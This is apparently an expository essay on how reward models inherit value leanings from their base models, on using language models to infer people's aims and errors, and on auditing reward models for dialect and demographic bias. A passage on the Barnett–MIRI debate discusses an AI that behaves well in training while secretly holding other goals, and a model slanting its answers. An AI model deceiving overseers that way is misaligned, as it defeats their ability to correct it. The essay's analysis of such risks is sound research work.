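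Suppose that people always prefer the clearer of two answers, and that the first number in the representation tracks clarity. In one base model, this number is 0.4 for the answer "Love" and 0.1 for "Freedom". In another, the values are swapped. If training gives clarity a weight of 2 and leaves the other weights at zero, the first reward model scores "Love" at 0.8 and "Freedom" at 0.2, and the second does the opposite. None of the training pairs mentioned love or freedom, and more pairs about clarity would widen the gap.

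The starting weights therefore act as a prior in the loose sense, like the starting point that MandRIL learns for inferring rewards, but they were trained to predict text.

Real preference pairs seem to leave many questions of value unanswered. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) examined two widely used preference datasets, UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF. On topics such as immigration and abortion, the preferred and rejected answers mostly took similar stances and differed in length, tone or writing style.

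Eisenstein and colleagues measured how much pretraining matters when the preference data stay the same. They pretrained five copies of the language model T5 that differed only in their random seed, which set the initial weights and the sample of training text. They then trained five reward models from each copy. All 25 were about equally accurate on held-out pairs. But when used to pick the best of 16 new answers, two reward models from different pretraining runs picked different answers more than half the time. Reward models from the same pretraining run agreed more often.

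Pretraining isn't the only source of disagreement. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) describes ten heads trained on one frozen Gemma model that still differed substantially in how far apart they scored the same two answers. Random variation like this would not favour any particular value, whereas a systematic lean shared by every reward model from one family would. *RewardBench 2* (2025) provides some evidence of such a lean. It found that reward models rank text from their own base model slightly higher than other reward models do, whichever preference data they trained on.

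### Agency and communion

In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) tested whether such leanings extend to values. They built on exhaustive token search, a method from *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) that scores every token in a reward model's vocabulary as an answer to a question. For "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", a reward model based on Google's Gemma scored versions of "Love" highest. One based on Meta's Llama scored versions of "Freedom" highest, even though the same developer had trained both models on the same preferences.

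The 2026 study covered ten reward models near the top of RewardBench, a public ranking. Four started from Gemma 2 and six from Llama 3. The study used 54 prompts, half asking for the best thing and half for the worst, with variations such as "the greatest thing of all time" and "the most terrible thing in the world". Christian and colleagues connected words with values using two dictionaries that psychologists had compiled and validated. One lists words about agency, meaning individual goals and achievement ("success", "freedom"), and communion, meaning relationships with others ("love", "family"). The other covers authority, care, fairness, loyalty and sanctity.

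For each prompt, they ranked the words by reward and took the median rank of each category. On the positive prompts, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. On the negative prompts, both differences reversed. Familiarity alone would not explain this reversal, because a model that simply gave high scores to familiar words would favour the same words on every prompt.

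The effect sizes were 0.40 to 0.43 in Cohen's d, which is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. If the ranks in both groups were normally distributed, a d of 0.4 would mean that a random draw from the higher group would rank above one from the lower group about 61% of the time. The two families therefore overlap a great deal.

The preferences are also relative, since even the Llama-based models had more communion words than agency words among their ten highest-scoring tokens. They averaged 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words, while Gemma-based models averaged 5 communion words and no agency words.

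Results for the second dictionary are harder to interpret. On positive prompts, Llama-based models favoured authority and fairness, and Gemma-based models favoured care, loyalty and sanctity. Only the difference for care reversed on negative prompts. Llama-based models ranked authority words higher on both kinds of prompt, which might reflect a preference for the words themselves rather than for what they stand for.

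Comparing these ten models isn't enough to establish that the base model causes the difference. Three of the four Gemma-based models have 27 billion parameters, and none of the Llama-based ones has more than 8 billion, so the difference could come from size instead of family. Their developers also used different data and training methods. Christian and colleagues therefore examined the base models directly and then trained their own reward models.

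### A reward function from two language models

If the lean comes from the base models, it should appear in their own answers. Christian and colleagues took 82 nouns about agency or communion that are single tokens for both families. They compared the probabilities that Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B gave these nouns as answers to the same prompts. Llama ranked agency words higher and Gemma ranked communion words higher, and the pattern again reversed on the negative prompts. This held for the instruction-tuned versions, from which their reward models start, and for the pretrained versions before them.

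A second comparison treats the difference between two language models as a reward function. It starts from the usual way of training a chatbot on a reward r, which is to find the policy π that maximises

average reward − k × KL(π ‖ π₁)

π₁ is the model before this training, and the KL divergence penalises moving away from it. The constant k sets the strength of the penalty. The best policy is

π₂(y | x) = π₁(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / k) / Z(x)

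Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = k × log(π₂(y | x) / π₁(y | x)) + k × log Z(x)

The last term is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it doesn't affect their order. We can therefore take any two models and calculate the reward that would turn the first into the second, even if the second wasn't trained from the first, as with Gemma and Llama. The first model only has to give some probability to every answer the second might give. This reward is called the implicit reward.

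In practice the raw log ratio is dominated by tokens that neither model would ever output. Christian and colleagues therefore weight it by the token's average probability under the two models. With p for the probability under the first model and q for the probability under the second, the score is

½(p + q) × (log q − log p)

The table shows the effect with invented probabilities.

| Token | p | q | Log ratio | Weighted score |
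|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Freedom" | 0.1 | 0.6 | 1.79 | 0.63 |
| A stray symbol | 0.000000000001 | 0.000001 | 13.8 | 0.000007 |

Without the weights, the stray symbol would look like the more important difference.

To check the score, Christian and colleagues trained a copy of Gemma to answer such prompts with one of ten words about authority, such as "duty" or "obedience". When they compared the copy with the original, those ten words ranked highest. Weighting by q alone worked equally well, but they preferred the average because with it, swapping the two models only changes the sign of each score.

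They next calculated the reward that would turn Gemma 2 2B into Llama 3.2 3B for the "greatest thing ever" prompt. Of 85,517 tokens, "Freedom" scored highest and "Love" scored second lowest, just above a formatting mark. "Freedom" also scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairings of Gemma 2 and Llama 3 models, which ranged from 1 to 70 billion parameters.

The gap between the two words mostly grew with model size. Christian and colleagues take this as a sign that the effect gets stronger, but the weighting could also explain it. If larger models concentrate their probability on a single answer, the score will grow even if they favour the same kinds of things as smaller models.

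Implicit rewards can also be sensitive to wording. Razin and colleagues trained ordinary reward models and models that use the log ratio as their score on the same pairs. The log-ratio models relied more on specific tokens, so raising the score of one answer could leave the score of a paraphrase unchanged or lower it. A high implicit reward for "Freedom" alone is therefore weaker evidence about a value than high implicit rewards across a list of related words.

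### How much preference data it takes

For their controlled runs, Christian and colleagues built reward models from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B with identical data and settings. One set of runs used the Skywork collection of about 77,000 preference pairs. The others used 13,000, 27,000, 53,000 or 106,000 pairs from the Unified Feedback collection. Every run made two passes through its data.

In the Skywork runs, the gap narrowed over roughly the first 4,000 steps and then stayed about the same until training ended at step 9,578. The pairs carried some information about these values, because training on them moved both models towards the middle. Gemma's scores rose for words such as "choice" and fell for "neighbors" and "volunteers", while Llama's rose for "families" and "compromises" and fell for "accuracy".

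The gap between the models stopped narrowing surprisingly early, after 4,000 steps. At 16 pairs per step, they had seen 64,000 pairs by then and had not finished their first pass through the data. Another full pass did not narrow the gap further.

Across the runs, the gap between Llama and Gemma was smaller with larger datasets, and the source of the data made little difference. Christian and colleagues estimate that it takes roughly 100,000 pairs or more to mitigate the gap. This estimate is based on two small models and one pair of values. It also doesn't separate the effect of more pairs from the effect of longer training, since runs with more pairs took more steps.

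Two further results suggest that 100,000 pairs will not always be enough. A reward model based on Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 3B favoured communion even more than the Gemma-based one did. This preference did not shrink during the Skywork run, and the model still differed from both others with 106,000 pairs.

Christian and colleagues also tested two reward models, one from Llama and one from Gemma, that another team had trained on more than 630,000 pairs. A large gap remained. But that team had kept the language model's original final layer alongside the reward head and added a regulariser, a term in the loss that preserves the network's ability to generate text. The regulariser may also have preserved the base model's values. Measuring how much of the gap it explains would require training on the same pairs without it.

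Most of these results come from one-word answers. The score for a word like "Freedom" is weak evidence of how a reward model would score a paragraph of advice in which freedom and loyalty conflict. Somewhat reassuringly, the 2025 paper found the same general patterns in high-scoring answers of several tokens. The controlled runs cover only models of 2 to 3 billion parameters from three families, all released in 2024, and newer families may have different or weaker leanings.

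### Other ways to weaken the lean

The most direct remedy is to collect pairs of answers that differ in values. Bhatia and colleagues tested this on chatbots rather than reward models. They took 9,453 prompts from UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF and had Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct write two answers to each, one supporting a position and one opposing it. They then trained Llama 3.2 3B to prefer the supporting answers. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on the pairs through the chatbot's own implicit reward, raised the average probability of supporting immigration by 0.53. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), which trains the chatbot against a separate reward model, left the probability unchanged. Bhatia and colleagues attribute this to PPO's penalty for moving away from the starting model, and a weaker penalty allowed larger changes.

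Averaging several reward models might cancel biases that run in different directions. Eisenstein and colleagues found that groups of reward models from different pretraining runs gave better results than groups from a single run. But averaging can't remove an error that every model in the group shares. For example, an average of reward models built on Gemma and Qwen would still favour communion over agency, compared with a reward model built on Llama.

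Developers can also edit a finished reward model. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) reduced some biases this way with little labelled data, but others persisted. *BiasReducer* (2026) first identifies which attributes of an answer affect the score and then adjusts the head to rely on them less. Both methods target surface features such as length and confidence. They might not work as well for a value such as communion, because a preference for it isn't always an error and someone would first have to decide how strong it should be.

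Developers can also change the language model before it becomes a reward model. *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (2026) cites several recent studies in which training on large synthetic datasets at an earlier stage made models more robustly aligned. Christian and colleagues recommend more attention to pretraining data, but they didn't test whether changing the data would remove the lean they found.

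### From scores to behaviour

Concurrent work found a similar persistence in what chatbots say. Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, used stories in which someone has baked a cake and asks for an opinion. The model learns how many stars the speaker would really give the cake and picks one of eight remarks, such as "not amazing". Murthy and colleagues assume a noisily rational speaker with three goals:

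utility = w₁ × information + w₂ × kindness + w₃ × impression

The last term measures how well the remark conveys the balance of honesty and kindness the speaker wants to project. The weights are inferred from the model's choices, much as IRL infers a reward from demonstrations.

Their eight training runs combined two base models (Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1), two preference datasets and two algorithms (DPO and PPO). The weights changed most in the first quarter of training. Each dataset shifted both models in a recognisable direction, and UltraFeedback led to more weight on information than HH-RLHF did. But Qwen kept a higher weight on information than Llama throughout, and the two profiles did not converge. The exception was the balance that the speaker wants to project, which ended at a similar value in all four PPO runs, possibly because they shared one reward model.

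These results and the controlled runs are good evidence that reward models inherit some preferences from their base models, and that ordinary amounts of preference data don't reliably remove them. They are much weaker evidence that the inherited preferences cause harm. Christian and colleagues argue that a chatbot will pick up whatever its reward model scores highest, but they did not train chatbots with the Llama-based and Gemma-based reward models and compare the results.

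The size of the effect on a chatbot would also depend on the chatbot's starting point. Suppose it initially answers "Love" 80% of the time and "Freedom" 20%, and k is 0.5.

| Reward model | Chance of "Love" after training |
|---|---|
| Scores both words equally | 80% |
| Scores "Love" 1 point higher | 97% |
| Scores "Freedom" 1 point higher | 35% |

If the chatbot and the reward model come from the same family, as in the second row, both start with the same lean. The penalty for moving away from the starting model doesn't remove that lean, because it keeps the chatbot close to a model that already has it.

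Neither "Love" nor "Freedom" is a wrong answer, and a small lean toward one may be harmless in a chatbot that writes code. It could matter more when the evidence about a person is evenly balanced. For example, a robot that used such a reward model to decide whether to leave someone to work alone or bring her colleague over might choose differently depending on which base model its developers had picked. The developers couldn't call either choice a mistake without knowing what she wanted. Christian and colleagues compare the reward models only with one another, not with people, so their results can't show whether Llama or Gemma is closer to anyone's actual values.

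## Whether pretrained models supply the missing assumptions about people

The training text that gives a base model its tendencies also contains many explanations of why people act as they do. Novelists, biographers and gossips describe what people wanted and what mistakes they made. Armstrong, who helped prove that behaviour alone cannot separate people's aims from their errors, has proposed using language models to supply the missing assumptions.

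### Armstrong's proposal

Stuart Russell questioned whether the impossibility result matters in practice. He pointed to a game that Garry Kasparov won against the chess computer Deep Blue in 1997. It would be ridiculous to conclude that Kasparov was trying to lose and won by mistake.

Armstrong agreed about that game, but he had played chess against his young daughter, tried to lose without making it obvious, and sometimes failed. A world champion playing in public for $700,000 wants to win, but he is probably not playing his best when he plays his daughter for 700,000 Monopoly dollars. An observer who doesn't already know what people care about would see both prizes as coloured paper and couldn't tell which one mattered to him.

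Armstrong therefore holds that the result still stands. But language models have learned from people's descriptions of their own normative assumptions, so a designer can elicit those assumptions by asking the model.

Armstrong tried this with GPT-3, a model from 2020. When he described the public match, GPT-3 answered that Kasparov definitely wanted to win, citing his passion for chess and the prize money. When he described the game with the daughter, it answered that Kasparov's intentions were hard to establish but that he probably cared more about encouraging her. Armstrong claimed only that GPT-3 had some judgement and that later models would have more.

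Answers like these can serve as a prior over aims. Suppose, for illustration, that a player who wants to win makes a certain weak move 5% of the time, and a player who wants to lose makes it 60% of the time.

| Game | Probability that he wants to win | After the weak move |
|---|---|---|
| In public, for money | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| At home, with his daughter | 0.20 | 0.02 |

The same move is probably a mistake in the first game and a kindness in the second. The 5% and 60% are also assumptions, because a planner that acts against its own aims would reverse them. A language model therefore has to supply a prior over people's aims and also an account of how people act on them, which LAIP's model does when it estimates likelihoods.

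Armstrong's tests were easy by today's standards. The prompts mentioned a famous player and the stakes, so GPT-3 could answer without analyzing any moves. He also asked only what Kasparov wanted, not whether a particular move was a mistake.

Newer models still have trouble inferring preferences from demonstrations. In *Inferring the Unspoken* (2025), Gemini 3.1 Pro correctly named about 63% of people's preferences between options and 52% of their preferences about sequences of steps. After demonstrations in which someone washed fruit before cutting it, Gemini frequently left out the washing. *Inferring the Unspoken* attributes this to Gemini responding to the most noticeable objects and missing the brief step that mattered. Gemini was presumably trained on plenty of text about washing fruit, but good assumptions about people don't help if the model overlooks the behaviour they apply to.

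Armstrong also expected later models to get better at recognising what else they would need to know about a person. *Ask, Relax, or Act?* (2026) tests a similar ability by giving models tasks in which the information about someone's preferences is only sometimes sufficient. Two of the models, Astra and Claude, recognised most of the cases where it was insufficient. Failures to act despite having enough information made up 303 of Astra's 321 wrong or unreadable decisions and 468 of Claude's 551. This is the safer kind of error, but it makes the models' success on the cases with insufficient information less impressive, since an assistant that never acted would get all of those right.

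### Barnett's stronger claim

Armstrong wanted language models to interpret behaviour. Matthew Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, argued that they could also judge outcomes. He thought GPT-4 could already distinguish good outcomes from bad ones about as well as an average person, and that it did so in text anyone could read. He expected that models that also handle images would soon let us ask whether any given outcome is good, and that their answers would serve as an adequate "human value function".

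Barnett was arguing against Eliezer Yudkowsky, Nate Soares and Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), who he thought had expected such a function to be very hard to specify. He did not claim that GPT-4 cares about human values, or that making AI safe is easy. A year later, he restated his point in terms of behaviour, saying that language models usually carry out an instruction as the user meant it, without taking the literal wording to an extreme.

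His evidence was mostly that GPT-4 gives reasonable answers to ethical questions and follows instructions sensibly. This evidence is informal, though many users would recognise the description. The bigger limitation for reward inference is that the average person's judgment of an outcome is not the reward function of the particular person whose preferences are being inferred.

*Can Language Models Reason about Individualistic Human Values and Preferences?* (2024) tested whether models could choose which statements a particular person would agree with. GPT-4o was right 54.8% of the time with no information about the person, which was better than random guessing. Given 200 of the person's other statements, it was right 63.5% of the time. Its guesses reflected some general knowledge of what people think, but a lot of evidence about one person improved them surprisingly little. No model in the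 study averaged above about 65%, though newer ones may do better.

### Objections about the answers

A reader of Armstrong's proposal objected that text of the form "she did this, so she must want that" is rare and often inaccurate, because people find goals hard to put into words. The reader suggested asking the model what someone with a given goal would do and inferring the goal from the answer, since people describe behaviour more accurately than motives. LAIP and GOOD already do roughly this.

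Pretrained models help less with errors than they might seem to. To learn what ambitious people do, a model needs text about people whom somebody has called ambitious. Shah and colleagues' system learned a demonstrator's biases from tasks with known rewards, but a pretrained model relies on writers' accounts of what people want. If politicians' memoirs always describe ambition as public duty, a model trained on them will predict that dutiful people seek promotion, and will then infer that the next person who seeks promotion has a sense of duty.

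In the proposal's favour, a large body of text includes rivals' accounts, private letters and psychologists' experiments on the biases that people fail to report, as well as memoirs. A model can learn from these that politicians' stated motives are unreliable. I expect mistaken text to make the model's answers less accurate, but not useless.

The answers can also change with the wording. Armstrong asked GPT-3 whether someone who shouts insults at people wants to help them, and it answered that this didn't sound likely. When he asked further, it answered that the insults might be meant to point out something those people had done wrong. Both answers are reasonable, but a robot would have to act on one of them.

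Wording matters even more when asking whether something was a mistake, because the question can already assume the answer it was supposed to elicit. "Why did she forget the salt?" implies an error, while "Why did she leave out the salt?" suggests a choice. *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?* (2024) and *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (2025) both examine how stable models' values are. The second varies answer length on everyday dilemmas and opinion questions.

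People's answers also depend on how someone asks, so demanding perfect consistency from a model would be unfair. A designer can average over many wordings to reduce random variation, but if every wording contains "forget" or "fail", the average will still lean towards error.

The models may also do well on common cases and badly on new ones. Armstrong himself warned that a system has to connect words such as "human" and "flourishing" to what people mean by them, and extend those words to situations where nobody has defined them. Soares argued against Barnett that knowing what to do when a woman in labour needs to get to hospital and the car has a flat tyre is weak evidence, because the hard part is picking out a concept that stays good when a powerful system optimises for it.

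Barnett replied that GPT-4 could nearly match ordinary people at this, and asked Soares to name something people can do that models would still be unable to do by 2028. Soares answered that ordinary people can't specify such a concept directly either. He also predicted, though he called this only tangentially relevant, that a model trained only on data up to 1990 would not think of an indirect solution, such as pointing a superintelligence at what people would want after long reflection.

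Another participant thought that by "human values" Barnett meant what people say when asked, while MIRI meant what they would conclude after far more thought. A robot carrying a mug mostly needs the first, as do most tasks in which researchers infer rewards. But Soares's worry also applies on a small scale. A robot that searches thousands of paths for the highest score will find any path that the scorer overrates, as Gumbsch and colleagues' robot did when its rewards rose but the nut never reached the peg.

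A model's own choices are also a poor substitute for its descriptions of people. In *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026) let people and five models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, choose their own goals. People explored gradually and differed from one another. Most of the models either kept exploiting the first solution they found or performed surprisingly badly, and separate runs of the same model hardly varied. These results suggest that a designer shouldn't treat the goals a model picks for itself as a sample of what people want, though they don't show that the models would describe people's goals wrongly.

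### Stating values and acting on them

The MIRI researchers' main reply to Barnett was about motivation. Yudkowsky's concern is that an AI can predict what people value without valuing it itself. He denies ever having argued that a superintelligence would misunderstand people because it knew too little about them, and he expected such a system to predict people's answers easily.

Barnett protested that he had never attributed the misunderstanding argument to them. He was talking about a function that people can inspect and query, which is different from knowledge that an AI might lie about or withhold. Bensinger found this distinction helpful, but said he didn't think MIRI had ever considered such a function an important part of the problem.

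Bensinger also argued that good preferences are harder to produce than good predictions because reality "bites back" at false beliefs but not at bad preferences. An AI with wrong ideas about chemistry will see its experiments fail, but an AI that doesn't care about people can be just as good at chemistry as one that does.

Another participant answered that training can penalise anything, so if half the training examples reward considerate behaviour, the AI will be penalised as much for wrong preferences as for false beliefs. Bensinger replied that an AI whose real goal was to calculate digits of pi would get the same rewards if it believed that pleasing its trainers would help it calculate them.

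This is the problem of planner–reward pairs again, with the AI as the demonstrator. Its good behaviour in training fits both an AI that wants what we want and one that wants something else and is waiting. Unlike the perverse planner, which makes the same predictions everywhere, the waiting AI will behave differently once it no longer needs anyone's approval, so a new setting could expose it, although perhaps too late.

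If a robot consults a language model to infer its owner's rewards and a separate program does the planning, the model only has to answer accurately. It doesn't have to share the owner's goals. A model with goals of its own might slant its answers, which would be a serious problem. But even an honest model could repeat an error from a memoir in its training data, change its answer when the question is reworded, or fail in a new situation.

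Even if a model gave excellent answers about people, that would still leave open what motivates it. Soares has guessed that being able to aim an AI at a chosen goal is at least 80% of the whole problem. Someone can therefore accept Armstrong's proposal, and much of Barnett's claim, without becoming much more optimistic about superintelligence.

### A test with known aims and errors

Whether a language model can tell mistakes from preferences is a question that researchers could answer by experiment. They would need cases in which somebody already knows the right answer. Suppose people cook in their own kitchens:

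1. Before starting, each cook privately writes down what she intends to make and how she likes it.
2. The researchers pick out moments that have two readings. A cook who adds no salt either forgot it or didn't want it.
3. The language model receives a description of what she did and of the circumstances, such as who is coming to dinner, and chooses a reading.
4. A panel of people does the same.
5. The researchers compare both sets of answers with the cooks' notes.

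The panel is necessary because a model could do well by repeating what most people would assume. Let h be the share of cases in which the panel's majority is right, and a the share in which the model agrees with the majority. If the model has no information beyond the common assumption, its agreements and disagreements will be unrelated to whether the majority is right, and its expected accuracy is

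a × h + (1 − a) × (1 − h)

Take 200 cases with two readings each. The majority is right in 140 of them, so h is 0.7.

| Model | Right when the majority is right | Right when the majority is wrong | Accuracy | Expected from agreement alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 140 of 140 | 0 of 60 | 70% | 70% |
| B | 130 of 140 | 24 of 60 | 77% | 63% |

Model A describes people's assumptions perfectly and adds nothing to them. Model B's answers differ from the majority's in 34 cases and are right in 24 of these, compared with about 10 if they had differed at random. Its answers therefore reflect something in the cooks' behaviour or circumstances that most people missed.

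The circumstances have to carry some information. If the researchers told each cook by coin toss to forget the salt or to dislike it, and the descriptions were otherwise identical, no observer could be right more than half the time. (A few such cases would still be worth including, because a model that scored well on them must have found a clue that the researchers left in by accident.)

The cooks' notes are also open to the same doubts as other statements, since a cook may not know how she likes her soup. Programs avoid this problem because the researchers write both the aim and the error. A language model could be shown paths from Shah and colleagues' simulated demonstrators and try to guess which bias and which reward produced each one. But a path on a grid has hardly any context, so this version would test the model's reasoning but little of what it has read about people.

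Several studies contain part of this design. *Can an LLM Learn Preferences from Choice Data?* (2024) tests whether a language model can learn a decision maker's preferences from her choices. It scores the model's recommendations in new situations against the choices that would be best for her. This is the right kind of score, but the study follows standard economics in assuming that choices reveal preferences, so her choices contain no mistakes for the model to detect.

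*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) does include mistakes, but language models make the choices. The researchers instructed the models to play characters with known priorities, then fitted a statistical model to their choices. Estimating the priorities and the decision errors together predicted new choices better than either estimating the priorities alone or assuming that the characters acted perfectly on their instructions.

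This is good evidence that an account of behaviour should leave room for errors, but weaker evidence that the method finds the right errors. The inferred priorities sometimes differed from the instructions, and the paper lists several possible reasons: the models may have carried out the instructions in their own way, the tasks may not have distinguished between similar priorities, or the assumed form of the errors may have been wrong. Better prediction can't show which of these is correct, just as it couldn't identify the better planner in Shah and colleagues' experiment.

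*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) also examines the agent's internal activity. The agent is gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, which made 3,194 decisions over 200 runs in grid worlds. The best move is always known. When the agent makes a worse one, it may have a false belief about where things are, prefer the wrong states, or fail to act on sound beliefs and preferences. The researchers train probes, small classifiers that read the agent's beliefs from the network's internal activity, and use IRL to estimate its preferences.

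This is close to what Armstrong and Mindermann suggested for Alice's poker programs, and it requires a similar assumption, that the activity a probe detects represents what the agent believes. It also works only for agents whose internals researchers can inspect. For people, an observer has to rely on behaviour, context and what a language model has learned about both.

### Describing an assumption and adopting it

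Even if a model passed the cooking test, trusting the text it was trained on would still be a normative assumption, which no test score can justify. Writing is a kind of behaviour, so the impossibility result applies to a library as it does to any other record of what people do. Every book in the library is consistent with the claim that people want health and writers mostly describe their wants correctly, but also with the claim that people want illness and writers always describe their wants backwards.

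Armstrong's proposal is compatible with this. He claims only that a language model has picked up the normative assumptions people already use, not that it can derive such assumptions from observation. There is a good practical case for using them, since every observer has to assume something and nobody follows the backwards reading in everyday life. The usual alternative is an engineer's formula such as noisy rationality, which leaves out bias and context altogether.

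But a description of what people count as a mistake can be accurate and still be a bad thing to act on. Imagine a model trained on school manuals from a time when teachers made left-handed children write with their right hands. Someone asks it why a girl keeps picking up her pen with her left hand, and it answers that she has a bad habit and needs help to break it. As a report of what the manuals assume, this is correct. A robot that adopted the assumption would keep moving the pen to her right hand, and more manuals would only make it more confident. (Which groups' assumptions today's models describe is a separate question, and one that researchers can measure.)

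The test with known aims and errors doesn't help here, because the researchers would first have to decide whether the left hand counts as an error. They can check facts, such as whether a cook knew that the salt was in the cupboard, but they can't look up whether a buyer who pays less after an insult is being irrational or standing up for himself. A model can estimate how many people hold each opinion, but someone still has to choose between them.

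A designer can at least separate the two steps. The robot in the kitchen can store "most people would call this a mistake" as a fact about most people, and ask the cook before adding salt. If she says she likes her soup that way, the designer needs to have already decided that the robot should give her answer more weight than the cookbooks.

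## Measuring whose values the prior carries

When a robot asks a language model what people usually mean by an act, the answer may fit some groups much better than others. In an invented example, a dinner guest leaves a little food on her plate, and a household robot has to decide whether to cook the dish again. She may have disliked it (reading A), or she may be politely showing that her host served plenty (reading B). A is right 90% of the time in the whole population, but only 30% of the time in her community. She also thanks the host warmly, which is 1.5 times as likely under B as under A.

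| Prior for A and B | A × likelihood | B × likelihood | Posterior for A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled: 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.9 × 1 = 0.90 | 0.1 × 1.5 = 0.15 | 86% |
| Her community: 0.3 and 0.7 | 0.3 × 1 = 0.30 | 0.7 × 1.5 = 1.05 | 22% |

The same behaviour leads to opposite conclusions, even though the pooled prior is accurate on average. If her community makes up 10% of the population and A is right about 97% of the time for everyone else, A is right 90% of the time overall. A test of average accuracy would not reveal the problem, so an audit has to compare groups. Researchers have done this by comparing reward models' scores with survey answers, translating the same text into another dialect, and changing one fact about the person in the prompt.

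### Comparing scores with survey answers

Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, tested seven open reward models. The main dataset contains the answers of 60 groups of Americans to 493 questions from Pew Research surveys. The measure has four steps:

1. Give the reward model a question with each possible answer, and record the scores.
2. Turn the scores into probabilities by taking the exponential of each and dividing by the total.
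3. Calculate the Wasserstein distance D between these probabilities and the group's answers. For ordered answers, this is the probability that has to move, multiplied by the number of places it moves.
4. Average 1 − D/(N − 1) over all questions, where N is the number of possible answers. The result is 1 for a perfect match.

Suppose the answers are "agree", "unsure" and "disagree", with scores of 1, 0 and −1. The probabilities are then 67%, 24% and 9%. If a group's answers split 20%, 30% and 50%, D is about 0.88 and the alignment is 1 − 0.88/2 = 0.56.

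On a second dataset, of people's conversations with chatbots, alignment with all respondents together ranged from 0.732 to 0.930 across reward models. Alignment depended more on the reward model than on the group. But the ranking of groups was similar across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.67 between pairs of models on the Pew questions. Agreement between models was strong for groups defined by income (0.91) or political party (0.83) and almost absent for citizenship (0.05). Alignment was highest with people from the American South with less formal education, and low with some religious groups and people with more extreme political views.

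The alignment measure itself could produce part of this ranking. A reward model that scores three answers equally gives each a probability of one third. Its alignment is 0.95 with a group that splits 40%, 30% and 30%, but only 0.65 with a group that splits 80%, 10% and 10%. The first group looks better represented only because its members disagree more. People with strong ideologies probably agree among themselves more than most groups do, which would lower their rank even if the reward models had no political lean. Ranking the groups against a model that scores every answer equally would show how much of the pattern remains when the model has no preferences.

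The scale of the scores also affects the alignment. Doubling all three scores in the earlier example lowers it from 0.56 to 0.42, although the order of the answers stays the same.

Elle also tested the models for stereotypes. In one question, a Christian and a Muslim run from the scene of a bombing, and the model has to choose who planted the bomb. The right answer is "unknown" unless the text adds that the Christian confessed. One reward model, Beaver, never gave "unknown" its highest score in this set of questions, while a small model based on Pythia tended to favour it.

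Another test has reward models choose among a stereotype, its opposite and an unrelated sentence. Two models favoured the stereotypes. Three others chose each option about equally often, even unrelated sentences such as "My dog wants a walk", so they may have been too poor at the task to show a bias. The seven models shared few patterns, although all did worse on questions about disabled people than on questions about some other groups. A developer would therefore have to test the particular reward model she intends to use.

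### The same content in two dialects

A dialect audit changes the dialect of a text while keeping its meaning, then checks whether the reward model still picks the better answer. It doesn't require anyone to decide which opinions are right. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) ran such an audit for African American Language (AAL), a variety of English with its own grammar and pronunciation.

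One study translated 1,843 prompts from the RewardBench test, along with a better and a worse answer to each, into African American Language (AAL), using rules that AAL speakers had checked. "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?" became "What my partner iPhone PIN?" One reward model scored the refusal higher for the original question, but after translation it scored the answer that gave out a PIN higher.

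All 17 reward models that Mire and colleagues tested became less accurate on text in African American Language (AAL), and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of them. On average, accuracy fell from 78% to 74%, so errors rose by nearly a fifth. They suggest this is partly because the datasets used to train reward models contain little AAL.

They also compared the models' scores for the same answer in the two dialects. All the models scored the mainstream version higher, with effect sizes (Cohen's d) from 0.44 to 1.03. But on 2,365 pairs based on AAL that people had written or spoken, the effects ranged from 0.34 in favour of mainstream English to 0.65 in favour of AAL. Six models significantly favoured mainstream English and nine favoured AAL.

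This second set had no prompts and consisted mostly of social media posts, text that reward models rarely see in training, so it isn't a clean comparison either. The machine translations can look unnatural. AAL-speaking linguistics students rated the pronunciation rules 4.69 out of 5 for preserving meaning but only 3.01 for naturalness, so some of the penalty may be for odd-looking text of any kind. An auditor could check this by also testing equally unusual spellings that belong to no dialect.

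When the prompt was in AAL, all 17 models scored a reply in mainstream English above one in AAL, with effect sizes from 0.34 to 0.85. Whether this is a fault depends on what AAL speakers want. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which AAL speakers rated a chatbot that used AAL as less desirable than one that used standard English, including on trustworthiness.

### The same answer for different people

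The most tightly controlled audit scores the same answer under two prompts. In *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026) wrote pairs of prompts that differ only in whether a person is black or white, or female or male. They used 1,737 pairs in which this should make no difference, such as requests for cooking instructions. A language model wrote 16 answers to each prompt. They kept the answers that would read the same for either person and scored each one under both prompts with the reward model Skywork-Reward-V2.

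Identical answers scored higher under the white prompt in 69.0% of comparisons and under the male prompt in 73.8%. The table shows the average difference in reward, grouped by the prompt each answer was originally for.

| Difference | Answers to white or male prompts | Answers to black or female prompts | All answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| White minus black prompt | +0.331 | +0.153 | +0.243 |
| Male minus female prompt | +0.379 | +0.088 | +0.236 |

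The last column is the harder one to interpret, although it looks like the main result. Rewards learned from pairs of answers have no common scale across prompts. A constant bonus for white or male prompts also doesn't affect a chatbot when training compares only answers to the same prompt. The bonus could do harm if a developer compared scores across prompts, for example by keeping only answers that scored above a fixed threshold.

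The difference between the first two columns affects training. It shows that answers get more reward under the kind of prompt they were written for. Demir and colleagues put this bonus at about 0.09 for race and 0.15 for gender, half the gap between the columns.

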